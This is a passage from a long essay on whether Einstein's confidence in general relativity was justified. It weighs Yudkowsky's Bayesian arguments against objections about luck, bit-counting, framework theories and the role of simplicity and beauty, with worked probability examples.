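Some other discoveries fit the third step better than others. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein's Arrogance*, reopened the debate, and a commenter called JoshuaZ compared several cases. Johannes Kepler's ellipses matched the planetary data so well, and showed such a simple relation between the orbits, that the evidence was overwhelming as soon as he had the idea. Newton's law of gravity then explained Kepler's results and much else.

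Early chemists, by contrast, could suppose either that a burning candle gives off a substance, phlogiston, or that it takes something from the air. Both ideas explained why a candle goes out in a closed vessel, and JoshuaZ thinks a good reasoner in 1680 might have preferred phlogiston. Settling the question took careful weighing and the discovery that some metals gain weight when they burn. JoshuaZ expects the same pattern with dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, as physicists slowly eliminate candidates.

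Another participant, lessdazed, answered that Yudkowsky was describing what a good enough reasoner could conclude, and that better thinking could often replace the missing data. Even if that is right, it weakens the defence of Einstein, because the evidence could justify certainty in a good enough reasoner without Einstein having used it well enough to be certain himself.

Some critics of *Einstein's Arrogance* object that its argument would give every theorist with a hunch ample grounds for believing it. One of them compares Einstein with the physicist George Stokes, who proposed in 1845 that the Earth drags along the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The theory explained why experiments had failed to detect any motion through the ether. Six years later Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in moving water and found that the water carried the light along at only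 part of its own speed. The critic takes this result as a refutation of Stokes's theory, and says that only hindsight distinguishes Stokes from Einstein.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the fact that Einstein was right, so it does not cover Stokes. For the same reason, Einstein could not have used it in 1915 to decide how confident to be. He could not assume that his equations were correct and infer that he must have had plenty of evidence for them. He had to judge the evidence directly, as Stokes did. The argument can help people decide afterwards whether his confidence was reasonable.

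### Einstein as a lucky draw

Hanson objects that Einstein's success does not show he had enough evidence to believe his theory, since he may have reasoned no better than other confident theorists and been lucky.

A simple model shows when luck is a good explanation. Suppose $N$ theorists each use the evidence to narrow the field to $k$ candidates, one of which is right, and then back one at random. Each has a chance of $1/k$, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

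$$1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^N.$$

If a thousand theorists guess blindly among 100 million theories, the chance that anyone succeeds is about one in 100,000. If fifty theorists have each narrowed the field to twenty, the chance is 92 per cent, although none of them has grounds for more than 5 per cent confidence in their own choice.

The winner in the second case still needed a great deal of evidence. Cutting 100 million theories down to twenty takes about 22 bits, and luck supplied only the last four or so. So Yudkowsky can be right that a discoverer must have had massive evidence even if Hanson is right that the discoverer was lucky. A theorist with 22 bits should be about 5 per cent confident in the chosen theory, and one with 31 bits about 95 per cent. Knowing that Einstein had "a lot" of evidence is not enough to determine which level of confidence was justified.

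Only about half a dozen people were seriously looking for a new law of gravity, among them Poincaré, Minkowski, Abraham and Nordström. If six theorists each picked one of twenty candidates at random, the chance that at least one would be right is 26 per cent. But Hanson's objection does not depend on many people having worked on gravity, since a confident theorist's success in any other field would have made just as good a story.

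Another commenter suggested that Einstein was lucky to bet on differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, while other physicists bet on other branches of mathematics. This does not fit the history well, because Einstein turned to differential geometry only when his work on accelerated motion required it.

In one of his two replies to the charge of luck, Yudkowsky told a commenter named Tarleton that people do not propose "literally quintillions of wrong complex theories" for every right one. Even if ten wrong theories appear for each right one, he argued, the theorists who guessed well must have had massive evidence. The model supports this, because with a hundred million possible theories and a success rate of one in eleven, luck supplied about 3.5 of the bits needed to identify the right theory and evidence supplied the other 23.

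But one in eleven is only 9 per cent, which would be a poor basis for certainty. Yudkowsky answers that bad evidence or bad thinking misled most of the theorists who failed, and that few of them had almost enough evidence and then guessed wrongly. The crowd would then contain a few people with excellent grounds for certainty and many with hardly any.

That is plausible, but a theorist also has to know which group he belongs to. One commenter imagined that Einstein had an even chance of being seriously biased, in which case he might have 20 bits of real evidence where he thought he had 30. With 100 million candidates, the probability that his theory is right would then be a little below 50 per cent, however strong the evidence looks to him. On this view, the eclipse tested Einstein's judgement as well as his theory. The doubt was reasonable, since he had been wrongly certain about the *Entwurf*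 theory in March 1914.

In his other reply, addressed to Hanson by name, Yudkowsky said he had picked Einstein as his example because Einstein had already been "lucky" once. Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single success. Suppose that ten theorists in a thousand are skilled and find the right theory half the time, while the other 990 choose at random among twenty candidates.

| | Skilled theorists | Others | Share who are skilled |
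|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Right once | 5 | 49.5 | 9% |
| Right twice in a row | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Right three times in a row | 1.25 | 0.12 | 91% |

After one success, luck is still about ten times as likely an explanation as skill, but after three successes skill is the more likely one. The second success supports Yudkowsky's case as much as the first.

The result depends heavily on how likely a lucky guess is assumed to be. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky assumed that only one theorist in a thousand has sufficient evidence, and concluded that Einstein, having succeeded, was more than 99.9 per cent likely to have had it. The calculation assumed that a theorist without sufficient evidence guesses blindly among 100 million theories. If that theorist chooses among twenty instead, the probability falls to less than 2 per cent.

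Failures also count, and in the table's model each wrong theory roughly halves the odds that its author is skilled. Special relativity and general relativity, counted as two successes, give a 50 per cent probability that Einstein was skilled. Counting the *Entwurf* theory as a failure lowers that to 35 per cent. One could instead leave it out as a stage on the way to general relativity. Mathematics can't settle which treatment is right, but leaving out failures too readily makes anyone look skilled. An unskilled theorist who makes ten attempts has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, so learning that someone was right at least once in ten tries raises the probability that they are skilled only from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

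It is also uncertain how far Einstein's success with special relativity carries over to his work on gravity. He had much less to go on there, and a person who is good at one kind of problem may be less good at another.

### Whether a short equation needs few bits

In the discussion of *Einstein's Arrogance*, Tom McCabe objected that the space of possible theories was never vast. In suitable units, Einstein's final equations read

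$$G_{\mu\nu}=8\pi T_{\mu\nu},$$

where $G_{\mu\nu}$ stands for the measure of curvature $R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac12 g_{\mu\nu}R$. McCabe could see no sensible way to change them. Curvature has to be proportional to matter and energy, the strength of gravity fixes the constant, and the left side has to be a tensor built from the metric. Yudkowsky replied sarcastically that it was "completely obvious" and made one wonder why Einstein had needed ten years.

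The equation is short because mathematicians and physicists had already defined the right quantities, so counting its symbols does not settle how simple it is. Five symbols chosen from a stock of 64 can form $2^{30}$ strings, about a billion, so even a formula this short could take 30 bits to specify. Most of those strings are nonsense, which lowers the count. But another commenter pointed out that $G_{\mu\nu}$ and $T_{\mu\nu}$ fill a page when written out in terms of the metric, and that by McCabe's standard every equation is simple, since each has the form $A = B$.

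Another commenter argued that the decision to describe gravity with the geometry of curved spacetime was far from obvious and took most of the bits. Once a theorist has made that decision, few theories are possible, as Lovelock later proved under stated conditions. McCabe replied that there were not many mathematical frameworks to try either. In his view, Einstein never had to sort through ten million theories, and he took so long because it is hard to work out what even one of them predicts.

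Yudkowsky's considered reply was that a theory can have few alternatives without being simple. Newton's law of gravity also looks inevitable, but only to someone who knows calculus and Kepler's laws and understands that forces change motion rather than maintain it. Each piece of this knowledge rules out a great many alternatives. If known facts rule out every alternative to Einstein's equations, then the evidence identified those equations, as Yudkowsky had claimed.

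He also accused McCabe of hindsight, saying that McCabe had started from the principles that turned out to matter and had not tried as hard to make some other theory look inevitable from other beliefs of the time. McCabe replied that doing so was mathematically impossible, because if the known facts imply one theory, they can imply a different one only if some of the supposed facts are false.

The logic is sound, but it would not have helped a theorist in 1913, who could not tell which of his supposed facts were false. The *Entwurf* theory had looked inevitable to Einstein and Grossmann in the same way. Hardly anyone in 1912 believed McCabe's own starting point, that matter curves spacetime.

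Yudkowsky's argument is the stronger one here, since narrowing down the theories did take information. But some of that information may not have been evidence. Einstein's preference for his own approach over Nordström's, for example, was largely philosophical. If that preference settled the choice among the last few candidates, it contributed only two or three bits, but in the model above that can be the difference between a well-founded belief and a lucky one.

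### Doubts about the ideal Bayesian

The argument rests on a general view of reasoning. In *Science Isn’t Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky calls Bayesian probability "the law that governs any tool you use", not just one set of statistical tools, and says this holds even for people who cannot calculate what it implies. An ideal Bayesian assigns a probability to every possible theory and revises all the probabilities correctly with each new fact. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein succeeded to the extent that his thinking approximated this ideal.

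Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the comparison is useful. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), he begins with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that takes every response from a gigantic table. Ngo supposes that the table lists the best response to everything that could happen in the next million years. Blockhead would then always act correctly, but nobody could learn how to reason by studying it, because it only looks things up.

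Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian is a similar case. To be sure of including the truth, it has to consider every way the universe could be, which in practice means every possible computer program. It then has to work out how each of these universes develops until the new evidence appears. Ngo does not regard this as thinking and sees no reason why human thinking should resemble it.

One commenter defended the ideal by comparing it to optics. Reading an optics textbook does not improve anyone's eyesight, but it can help a person work out that a line that looks bent is straight. Yudkowsky's first step is useful in this way. A method cannot usually find the right theory among 100 million unless it responds to facts that distinguish them, whether or not it resembles Bayes's rule. But this limit applies to methods that usually succeed, and one success does not show that Einstein had such a method.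 A theorist whose method finds the right theory may also still not know how sure to be.

Ngo (2024), in *Why I’m not a Bayesian*, objects more directly to counting bits of evidence. Bits make sense when someone is guessing whether a stranger is called Mark, because the possible names are known and each clue rules some of them out. Ngo calls it nonsense to describe scientific discovery this way. If every physicist with a doctorate in the field had contributed one usable bit towards uniting quantum theory with general relativity, physicists would have solved that problem many times over. They have not, because most of the work of science is building elaborate models, and Bayesian theory offers almost no guidance on how to do that.

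The example does less damage to Yudkowsky's argument than Ngo thinks. A thousand physicists may all rule out the same theories, in which case their bits of evidence can't be summed, and Yudkowsky never claimed that every physicist supplies a new bit. But Ngo's point about model-building fits Einstein well. Counting bits leaves out the calculations that occupied Einstein between 1912 and 1915, the part of his work that took longest, because an ideal Bayesian sees every consequence of a theory at once and would have gained nothing from them.

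The count also requires a list of possibilities. In a reply to Ngo, Sarah Constantin pointed out that nobody can apply Bayes's rule without a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities, which people rarely have for the questions they argue about. She cited a formal debate on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The debate took a great deal of preparation, and its result depended heavily on prior assumptions that the participants had not debated.

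Yudkowsky chose the figure of 100 million candidate theories for illustration, but the result depends on it. If Einstein had 32 bits of evidence, his theory would be about 98 per cent probable with 100 million candidates, but less than half of 1 per cent probable with a trillion. Yudkowsky avoids having to know the true number by arguing that Einstein must have had enough evidence because he succeeded, which leaves open the possibility that he was lucky.

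*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a post from August 2025, examines the theorems that are supposed to make Bayesian reasoning the standard for everyone. The best-known ones concern coherence, the requirement that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. A bookmaker can sell an incoherent person a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. According to the post, these theorems show a benefit only for perfect coherence, so they offer little to someone who merely comes close. A coherent person can also be badly wrong.

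According to the post, two other properties matter more. A good reasoner should get closer to the truth as evidence accumulates, and should be calibrated, so that about 90 per cent of the statements made with 90 per cent confidence are true. In simple problems, a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability at the start will eventually reach it. That guarantee can fail in problems with infinitely many dimensions, which according to the post include Einstein's. The statisticians David Freedman and Persi Diaconis constructed cases in which a Bayesian with an unsuitable prior never converges on the truth, however much data there is.

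Einstein's certainty is no sign that he was right to be certain, because every coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, even one with an absurd prior. A commenter who favours Bayesian methods replied that such objections dwell on mathematical details and miss the larger point that Bayes's rule is a simplified but largely correct account of learning. That may be true of learning in general, but only a record of Einstein's confident statements could show that his own confidence was calibrated.

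Ngo makes a related point in *Against strong bayesianism*, through an imaginary conversation between a Bayesian and a sceptic. Predicting a result in advance helps people because it stops them from adjusting their reasons to fit the answer. It wouldn't help an ideal Bayesian, who would give the result the same weight afterwards. Einstein's figure for the bending of starlight was a prediction made in advance.

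## The argument that known laws predict the form of unknown ones

Einstein had few measurements of gravity, so counting bits does not explain where his evidence came from. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that it came from the rest of physics, and that Einstein studied the known laws, learned what physical laws tend to be like, and used this to predict the next one.

On this view, Einstein's armchair work was still ordinary induction, because he reasoned from known laws to a new one just as people reason from observed cases to new ones. Yudkowsky concludes that the laws' "common character is strong enough to predict the correct form of one law" from the others.

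He reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows.

1. People in a closed room cannot tell how fast the room is moving, so absolute speed should have no place in physics. Special relativity removed it.
2. Einstein tried to remove absolute acceleration in the same way. A room that accelerates northward should be indistinguishable from a room at rest while the rest of the universe accelerates southward.
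3. Inertial and gravitational mass are always equal, so gravity should be a kind of inertia. A planet should follow the straightest path through a curved spacetime.
4. The new theory had to respect special relativity and conserve energy and momentum, as other laws do.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary Earth where physicists kept Lorentz's idea that motion through the ether shortens bodies. They add a correction to Newton's law for Mercury's orbit, another when clocks in aeroplanes run fast, and more as anomalies turn up. Eventually someone unites all the corrections in the equations of general relativity, and everyone agrees that nobody could have found them with less data. Yudkowsky thinks they would be wrong, because Einstein found them with less by making better use of the data he had.

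Lovelock's theorem assumes that the field equations contain no derivatives above the second. This might be one such shared feature, since Newton's equation for the gravitational potential and Maxwell's equations also contain none. No measurement in 1915 excluded higher derivatives with small effects, so a theorist who left them out was relying on the usual form of physical laws.

### How evidence about some laws bears on another

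*The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) formalizes this kind of inference with a hierarchical Bayesian model. It distinguishes specific theories from framework theories, the abstract principles that determine which specific theories are worth considering. Each framework has a probability and assigns probabilities to the specific theories it generates. Data test the specific theories directly, and a framework gains support when the theories it makes probable fit the data well.

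Henderson and colleagues do not discuss Einstein, but the model is easy to apply to him. Let $D$ be the evidence about the known laws, $F$ a framework and $L$ a candidate for the unknown law. If the known laws bear on $L$ only through the framework, the probability of $L$ before anyone tests it is

$$P(L\mid D)=\sum_F P(L\mid F)\,P(F\mid D).$$

Suppose there are 100 candidate laws of gravity, and ten of them share certain features, such as conserving energy and keeping their form for all observers in uniform motion. A reasoner considers two frameworks. In the uniform framework, every law of nature has these features, so each of the ten candidates has a probability of 1/10. In the mixed framework, laws need not have these features, and each of the 100 candidates has a probability of 1/100. The reasoner gives the uniform framework only a 1 per cent chance.

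A known law is ten times as likely to have the features under the uniform framework, so each one that has them multiplies the odds of that framework by ten.

| Known laws with the features | Uniform framework | Gravity has the features | Each of the ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% | 9.9% |

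After three laws, the ten candidates together have a probability of 92 per cent, although the reasoner has no data on gravity. This reasoning tracks evidence, because a single known law without the features would have eliminated the uniform framework and made all 100 candidates equally probable again.

The figures in the last column can never rise above 10 per cent, however many laws the reasoner examines. Evidence about other laws can make someone nearly certain what kind of law to expect without showing which law it is.

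Henderson and colleagues describe a computer experiment from 2006 with the same pattern. A program had to infer the causal links among 16 variables, some of them diseases and others symptoms. After 20 examples it had learned the general rule that diseases cause symptoms and never the reverse, but it could not yet identify any individual link. With the rule and a few more examples, it identified the links almost perfectly. Another program, which started with every possible network of links equally probable, kept inferring links that the rule forbids, such as symptoms causing diseases.

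The model also weakens Constantin's objection that nobody has a complete list of possibilities. A framework assigns a probability to any theory that someone can construct from it, including theories nobody has thought of yet.

This does not show that Einstein reasoned in this way. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* disputes the claim that his reasoning must have had a Bayesian component to reach the right answer, and argues that other statistical methods can succeed without approximating a Bayesian calculation. Einstein assigned no probabilities to frameworks. Norton describes the same steps more simply, saying that Einstein eliminated theories that violate established principles. But Norton's account takes those principles as given, whereas the hierarchical model explains why a theorist may extend them to gravity and how far to trust them there.

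### Choosing which resemblances matter

The example assumed that the reasoner knew which features to look for. The known laws of 1912 shared many features, some of which did not extend to gravity. For instance, they all described events in a spacetime that matter could not affect. A reasoner who expected every physical law to share this feature would have looked for a theory of gravity in flat spacetime, as Nordström did. The reasoner would then have used the same arithmetic to assign ten wrong candidates a combined probability of 92 per cent.

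Einstein gave up that resemblance and extended another, the idea that absolute motion does not exist. Yudkowsky uses this as his main example of learning from an earlier law, but the extension did not succeed as he describes. Einstein later accepted that general relativity does not make all motion relative. One commenter on the essay also points out that a person in a closed room can measure the room's acceleration, even if gravity would feel the same.

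Electromagnetism is a clearer case of one law guiding the search for another. Einstein's *Entwurf* equations, which were wrong, had the structure of Maxwell's theory, and if Janssen and Renn are right, so did the correct equations that replaced them. The resemblance narrowed the search, but Einstein could not have used it to determine which set was correct.

In Yudkowsky's favour, the particle physicists who later started from an ordinary field in flat spacetime also arrived at Einstein's equations. Familiar features of other laws can therefore lead to general relativity even from the wrong picture of spacetime. However, those physicists had the bending of starlight to help them.

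The philosopher John Earman calls a scientific revolution weak when scientists adopt a theory that was already possible within their framework, and strong when the possibility itself is new. Henderson and colleagues claim to model only weak revolutions. They doubt that purely strong ones are common, because older frameworks usually guide the discovery. General relativity seems to be a mixture of the two. Einstein took conservation of energy and momentum from older physics, but no earlier law described a spacetime that responds to matter.

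Yudkowsky's dispute with McCabe continued in the comments on this essay. A reader asked whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind, since he now seemed to agree that there were few theories to choose from. He replied that McCabe had treated the search space as small from the beginning and overlooked the work of narrowing it. Another commenter answered that other people had done most of that work by establishing conservation of energy and the relevant mathematics, leaving Einstein to see that geometry could describe gravity and then get the derivation right.

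That commenter added that Einstein developed both theories of relativity by questioning a background assumption, first that time is the same for everyone and then that space is Euclidean. If so, Einstein succeeded partly by recognising where the next law would differ from earlier ones, which the hierarchical model does not explain.

### The mistakes between 1913 and 1915

Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein completed this long chain of reasoning "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence" to correct. He also believed that Einstein used Mercury's orbit only at the end, to check his answer.

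The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments that he would love to believe this but that it did not match the accounts he had read. Einstein had abandoned general covariance from 1913 to 1915 because of the hole argument. Aaronson wrote that one of the main reasons Einstein returned to it was that his figure for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. Aaronson asked whether it was possible that "not even Einstein was a Bayesian superintelligence". Yudkowsky accepted the correction and agreed that Einstein "wasn't even close".

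Aaronson was right about the detour but probably gave Mercury too much credit for ending it, since Einstein had kept the theory for two years despite its bad figure for Mercury's orbit. The problem with the orbit was also too old to count as "further" evidence. Yudkowsky's sentence may be literally true, since no new measurement ended the detour, but it is misleading because Einstein made serious mistakes and had used Mercury as a test long before he finished general relativity.

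Einstein knew the same laws of physics in 1913 as in 1915, yet he derived different field equations from them. The character of those laws was therefore not enough to lead him to the right equations in 1913, though it might have been enough for a reasoner who made no errors. A real theorist has to allow for the chance of a mistake in the derivation, and cannot work out that chance from the known laws.

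Yudkowsky briefly considers how Einstein could have known that he had reasoned correctly. He says he can only reply that people should not criticise those who turn out to be right, and should wait until they are wrong. Einstein was also certain about the *Entwurf* theory, which turned out to be wrong, so by that rule it is fair to criticise his confidence in it.

### Whether a short list of theories is enough

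Aaronson's correction has led some readers to a more modest version of the argument, in which Einstein used reasoning to narrow a very large number of theories to a few, and then needed observations to find the right one.

One reader argued that narrowing thousands of theories down to four is a great achievement, but that even people who fully trust the theorist's reasoning should not then believe whichever one the theorist picks. Someone who picks one of the four at random will be wrong three times in four. If the reasoning left only one theory, the theorist could be confident in it without a test, but this reader doubted that the history of science contains clear cases of this.

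A defender of Yudkowsky answered that his main point still holds, because if Einstein could find the right theory among millions by checking a couple of numbers, he must already have ruled out nearly all the others.

Both are right. Narrowing a million theories to four takes about 18 bits of evidence, but each remaining theory then has a probability of only 25 per cent, and raising one of them to 99 per cent takes about eight more bits.

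Mercury could have supplied much of the rest. Suppose a wrong theory might give any value from 100″ per century backwards to 100″ forwards, with equal probability. The measured excess of 45″ ± 5″ covers one twentieth of that range. A match therefore multiplies a theory's odds by about 20, which raises the probability of one of four equally likely theories from 25 to 87 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the right theory is missing from the list, the probability after the match is 81 per cent. The match would therefore have justified strong confidence in November 1915, though not certainty.

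There were about four theories to compare at that point: Newton's law without any unseen matter, Nordström's theory, the *Entwurf* theory and Einstein's new equations. Only the new equations fit Mercury's orbit, but both the version of 11 November and the final one did so. Einstein chose between them by reasoning about energy and momentum, so a principle taken from other laws also helped him after the observation had ruled out the other theories.

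How much confidence a scientist needs also depends on the decision being made. Yudkowsky begins *Einstein's Speed* by pointing out that scientists must decide which ideas to test before they have the results. A probability of 25 per cent is far too low for Einstein to say that his theory is correct, but it is ample reason to spend years working on it or to send an expedition to observe an eclipse.

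### Patterns that misled physicists

Physicists had tried to extend the form of a successful law before, with mixed results. *The Compulsion for Pseudo Mechanisms*, a 2025 essay, quotes the historian Friedrich Steinle on the French physicists who followed Pierre-Simon Laplace in the early nineteenth century. Impressed by Newton's account of the planets, they assumed that all natural phenomena come from particles attracting and repelling each other along the straight line between them. They applied this to heat, electricity and magnetism.

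Steinle says that their mathematical tools suited some questions and led them to overlook others. They also looked down on broad, qualitative experiments, and the most important research on the first electric battery took place outside France. In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current turns a compass needle sideways, neither attracting nor repelling it. James Clerk Maxwell later built his theory of electromagnetism on Michael Faraday's lines of force, against the prevailing belief in action at a distance.

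In the numerical example, one known law raises the probability of the uniform framework from 1 to only 9 per cent, so Newton's law of gravity alone was a weak basis for predicting the form of all other laws. The discovery in the 1780s that electric charges also obey an inverse-square law would have raised the probability to about 50 per cent.

Einstein could draw on more laws, and more varied ones. But the example treats each law as independent evidence, and the laws of physics were not independent, because physicists often modelled new theories on old ones. If they looked only for laws with certain features, the laws they found would have those features whether or not the rest of nature did. In the extreme case, the second and third laws add no evidence and the reasoner stays at 9 per cent.

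Einstein's later work is another warning. He spent his last decades looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and hoped quantum effects would follow from it. A commenter on *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the essay, notes that most leading physicists considered this a dead end and turned to new discoveries about atomic nuclei and particles. Einstein was generalising from two classical laws when the newest evidence about the character of physical law came from quantum theory.

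Yudkowsky also counts Einstein's refusal to believe that God plays dice as a victory. That is true only if quantum theory involves no real chance, as in the many-worlds interpretation that Yudkowsky favours. Physicists still disagree about whether it does.

### Why history remembers the theorist with the least evidence

Yudkowsky himself warns that Einstein's example can mislead because of what he calls a priority bias. People remember who solved a problem first, and that is often the person who needed the least evidence. Other theorists might have reached the same answer a few years later with more data and less risk, but few people would know their names.

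This caution counts against his earlier argument in *Einstein's Arrogance* that a discoverer probably has much more evidence than he needs. Suppose ten theorists are following the evidence for a theory as it accumulates. The boldest announces the theory when its probability reaches 50 per cent, the next at 55, and so on up to the most careful, who waits for 95. If the theory is true, the boldest gets the credit, although announcements at that level of evidence are wrong half the time. The person credited with a discovery therefore tends to be someone who had little more evidence than he needed.

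The effect was probably weaker for general relativity because most of the relevant evidence was old and Einstein had few competitors, although Hilbert put him under pressure in the last weeks.

In the sequel, Yudkowsky lists other ways Einstein could have ended up as one of the many brilliant people who never did anything famous. He might have picked a less important problem, approached it from the wrong side, given up too early or lost to a rival. A commenter objected that Einstein may have avoided these failures because he was unusually good at choosing problems and recovering from wrong turns. Einstein's recovery from the *Entwurf* theory supports the objection. Others pointed to luck, such as having Grossmann as a friend when he needed the mathematics of curved spaces.

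A reader of *Einstein's Speed* asked what percentage of the people who tried Einstein's method were right, and suggested Aristotle, Marx and Freud as failures. Yudkowsky gives no figure. He tells his readers to remember the famous cases where armchair reasoning failed, and to rely on it only when experiments are too costly or dangerous. He suggests that people who want to improve at it practise on questions whose answers will become known, perhaps by betting in small prediction markets.

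## Whether simplicity and beauty are evidence of truth

In later life Einstein explained his success by saying that nature is mathematically simple. He made the case most fully in a lecture at Oxford on 10 June 1933, *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (Einstein, 1934). In a well-known translation, he says that experience so far justifies the belief that "nature is the realization of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas". The English text reprinted in the journal *Philosophy of Science* in 1934 makes a weaker claim, that nature realises "the ideal of mathematical simplicity".

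Einstein told his audience that logic alone yields no knowledge of the world and that experience remains the only test of whether a piece of mathematics is useful in physics. But he noted that Newton's theory and general relativity start from very different principles and yet agree with most of the same observations. He concluded that nobody can deduce such principles from data, so theorists have to invent them, and he thought they should look for the simplest.

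Einstein's first example was general relativity. If we assume a four-dimensional spacetime with a metric and look for the simplest laws the metric can satisfy, we get his theory of gravity in empty space. The restriction to empty space matters because both the final equations and the simpler guess $R_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$ reduce to $R_{\mu\nu}=0$ there, but the guess is wrong wherever there is ordinary matter. Even in empty space, a law that sets all curvature to zero would be at least as simple as $R_{\mu\nu}=0$, but it would leave no gravity, so Einstein was tacitly asking for the simplest law that still lets planets orbit the Sun.

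He also mentioned Maxwell's equations, which he obtained as the simplest laws for another kind of field. Another example was "semivectors", mathematical objects that he and his colleague Walther Mayer had devised. He hoped they would explain why there are two kinds of charged particle with different masses. The physicist Valentine Bargmann soon showed that semivectors were combinations of quantities already in use for the electron.

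### How Einstein came to believe it

Norton found that the young Einstein would have rejected this doctrine. As a student he neglected mathematics because he could not tell which branches mattered. When Minkowski recast special relativity as four-dimensional geometry, Einstein reportedly dismissed the method as "superfluous learnedness". His opinion began to change in October 1912, when he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had gained enormous respect for mathematics and had until then considered its subtler parts a luxury.

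According to Norton, the events of November 1915 completed the change, and the "experience" that Einstein cited at Oxford was largely his own. Historians dispute how far mathematics led him that month, but he remembered being led by it.

Even then, he put observation ahead of mathematics. In 1918 Hermann Weyl extended the geometry of general relativity to include electromagnetism. In Weyl's theory the rate of a clock depends on where it has been, so atoms with different histories would emit light of different frequencies, and the sharp spectral lines astronomers observe could not exist. Einstein called the theory a stroke of genius and told Weyl that, apart from its agreement with reality, it was "a grand intellectual achievement".

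Norton (2020), in *Philosophy in Einstein's Science*, describes Einstein's 1933 doctrine as a working method. Einstein adopted whatever philosophy seemed likely to lead him to new theories, and in 1949 he wrote that a scientist must look like an "unscrupulous opportunist" to a philosopher with a system. In 1933 he was looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and he warned his Oxford audience that a physicist's hopes for the future may influence his view of the past too much.

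Norton doubts the doctrine itself, partly because mathematicians keep inventing new notation to suit new theories. Physicists spent a quarter of a century expressing quantum theory awkwardly in classical terms. Several rival formulations appeared from 1925 onwards, and it took more mathematical work to express the theory naturally in terms of linear operators. Its simple form today is partly the result of that work. The objection is weaker for general relativity, because Gregorio Ricci and Levi-Civita had already published the necessary calculus in 1901. But even that calculus did not fit the theory perfectly, and Levi-Civita made an important improvement to it in 1917.

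There may also be a selection effect. Suppose half of all true laws are simple, and physicists find 80 per cent of the simple ones but only 10 per cent of the complicated ones. Then about 89 per cent of the laws in their textbooks will be simple, even though simple and complicated laws are equally common in nature.

Norton adds that one success is not enough to tell a good method from a bad one that got lucky. A unified theory could have given Einstein a second success, but he never completed one that other physicists accepted.

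### Dirac's stronger claim

Paul Dirac, who found an equation for the electron consistent with special relativity, gave beauty a larger role. Dirac (1963) wrote in *Scientific American* that it is more important for equations to be beautiful than to fit experiment. His example was Erwin Schrödinger, whose first equation for the electron respected special relativity but gave wrong results for hydrogen, so he published a cruder version that fitted better. Dirac thought Schrödinger should have trusted the first equation, because the discrepancy arose only from the electron's spin, which nobody had yet taken into account.

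The example supports Dirac less than he suggests. The equation that Schrödinger set aside describes particles without spin. The electron has spin, so describing it required a different equation, which Dirac found in 1928.

Dirac applied the same view to general relativity. In *The Excellence of Einstein's theory of gravitation*, a talk for a 1978 symposium in Munich, he asked whether physicists should have considered the theory wrong if a well-confirmed observation had contradicted it. He answered "emphatically No" and expected the fault to lie in some secondary feature of the case. In *Why We Believe in the Einstein Theory* (1980), he called the theory's beauty "the real reason" for believing in it.

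He regarded any theory, including general relativity, as temporary and expected a discrepancy to lead to improvements. But he thought the idea that a force such as gravity can be a property of space was permanent. That is easier to defend than Einstein's view in 1919 that any change would destroy the theory, but it doesn't single out general relativity, because Nordström's theory also describes gravity through the geometry of spacetime.

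Dirac thought special relativity had already survived such a discrepancy. Faint microwave radiation reaches the Earth from every direction, but it looks equally strong in all directions only to an observer in one particular state of motion. Dirac concluded that there is a state of absolute rest, and that physicists were right to keep the theory because its mathematics is beautiful. Most physicists see no contradiction between the radiation and special relativity. The theory requires the laws of physics to be the same for all observers in uniform motion, but it allows the contents of the universe to have an average state of motion, just as the air in a room does. So the example doesn't show that beauty can outweigh a failed prediction.

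In *Dirac and the Aesthetic Evaluation of Theories*, the philosopher McAllister gives a better argument on Dirac's behalf. Many philosophers of science accepted that beauty could suggest ideas to a scientist but excluded it from the testing of those ideas. McAllister replies that tests alone often don't settle what to believe. As the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out, a theory yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Scientists need some other ground for deciding what to reject, and Dirac used beauty.

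How much this allows depends on how well they have checked the other assumptions. Let $p$ be someone's confidence in the theory before the test and $q$ their confidence in everything else that the prediction required. If a discrepancy appears whenever either is wrong, the theory's probability afterwards is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the theory and 80 per cent sure of the rest should still give the theory a 64 per cent chance. If they were 99 per cent sure of the rest, the theory's chance would fall to 8 per cent. To keep it at even odds, they would have had to be 99 per cent sure of the theory beforehand. Dirac was talking about a well-confirmed discrepancy, so $q$ is high and beauty alone would have to make the theory nearly certain, but he gave no argument that it can.

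He asserted that Einstein was guided only by the beauty of the equations when building the theory. The Zurich notebook, with its repeated checks against Newton's law and the conservation of energy, contradicts this. McAllister notes that the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar doubted the claim.

Dirac also used beauty to reject theories. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, agreed with measurements to within a few parts per million, but physicists had to use a procedure that removed infinite quantities from the calculations. Dirac found the procedure ugly and refused to accept the theory as satisfactory.

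### What elegance can mean

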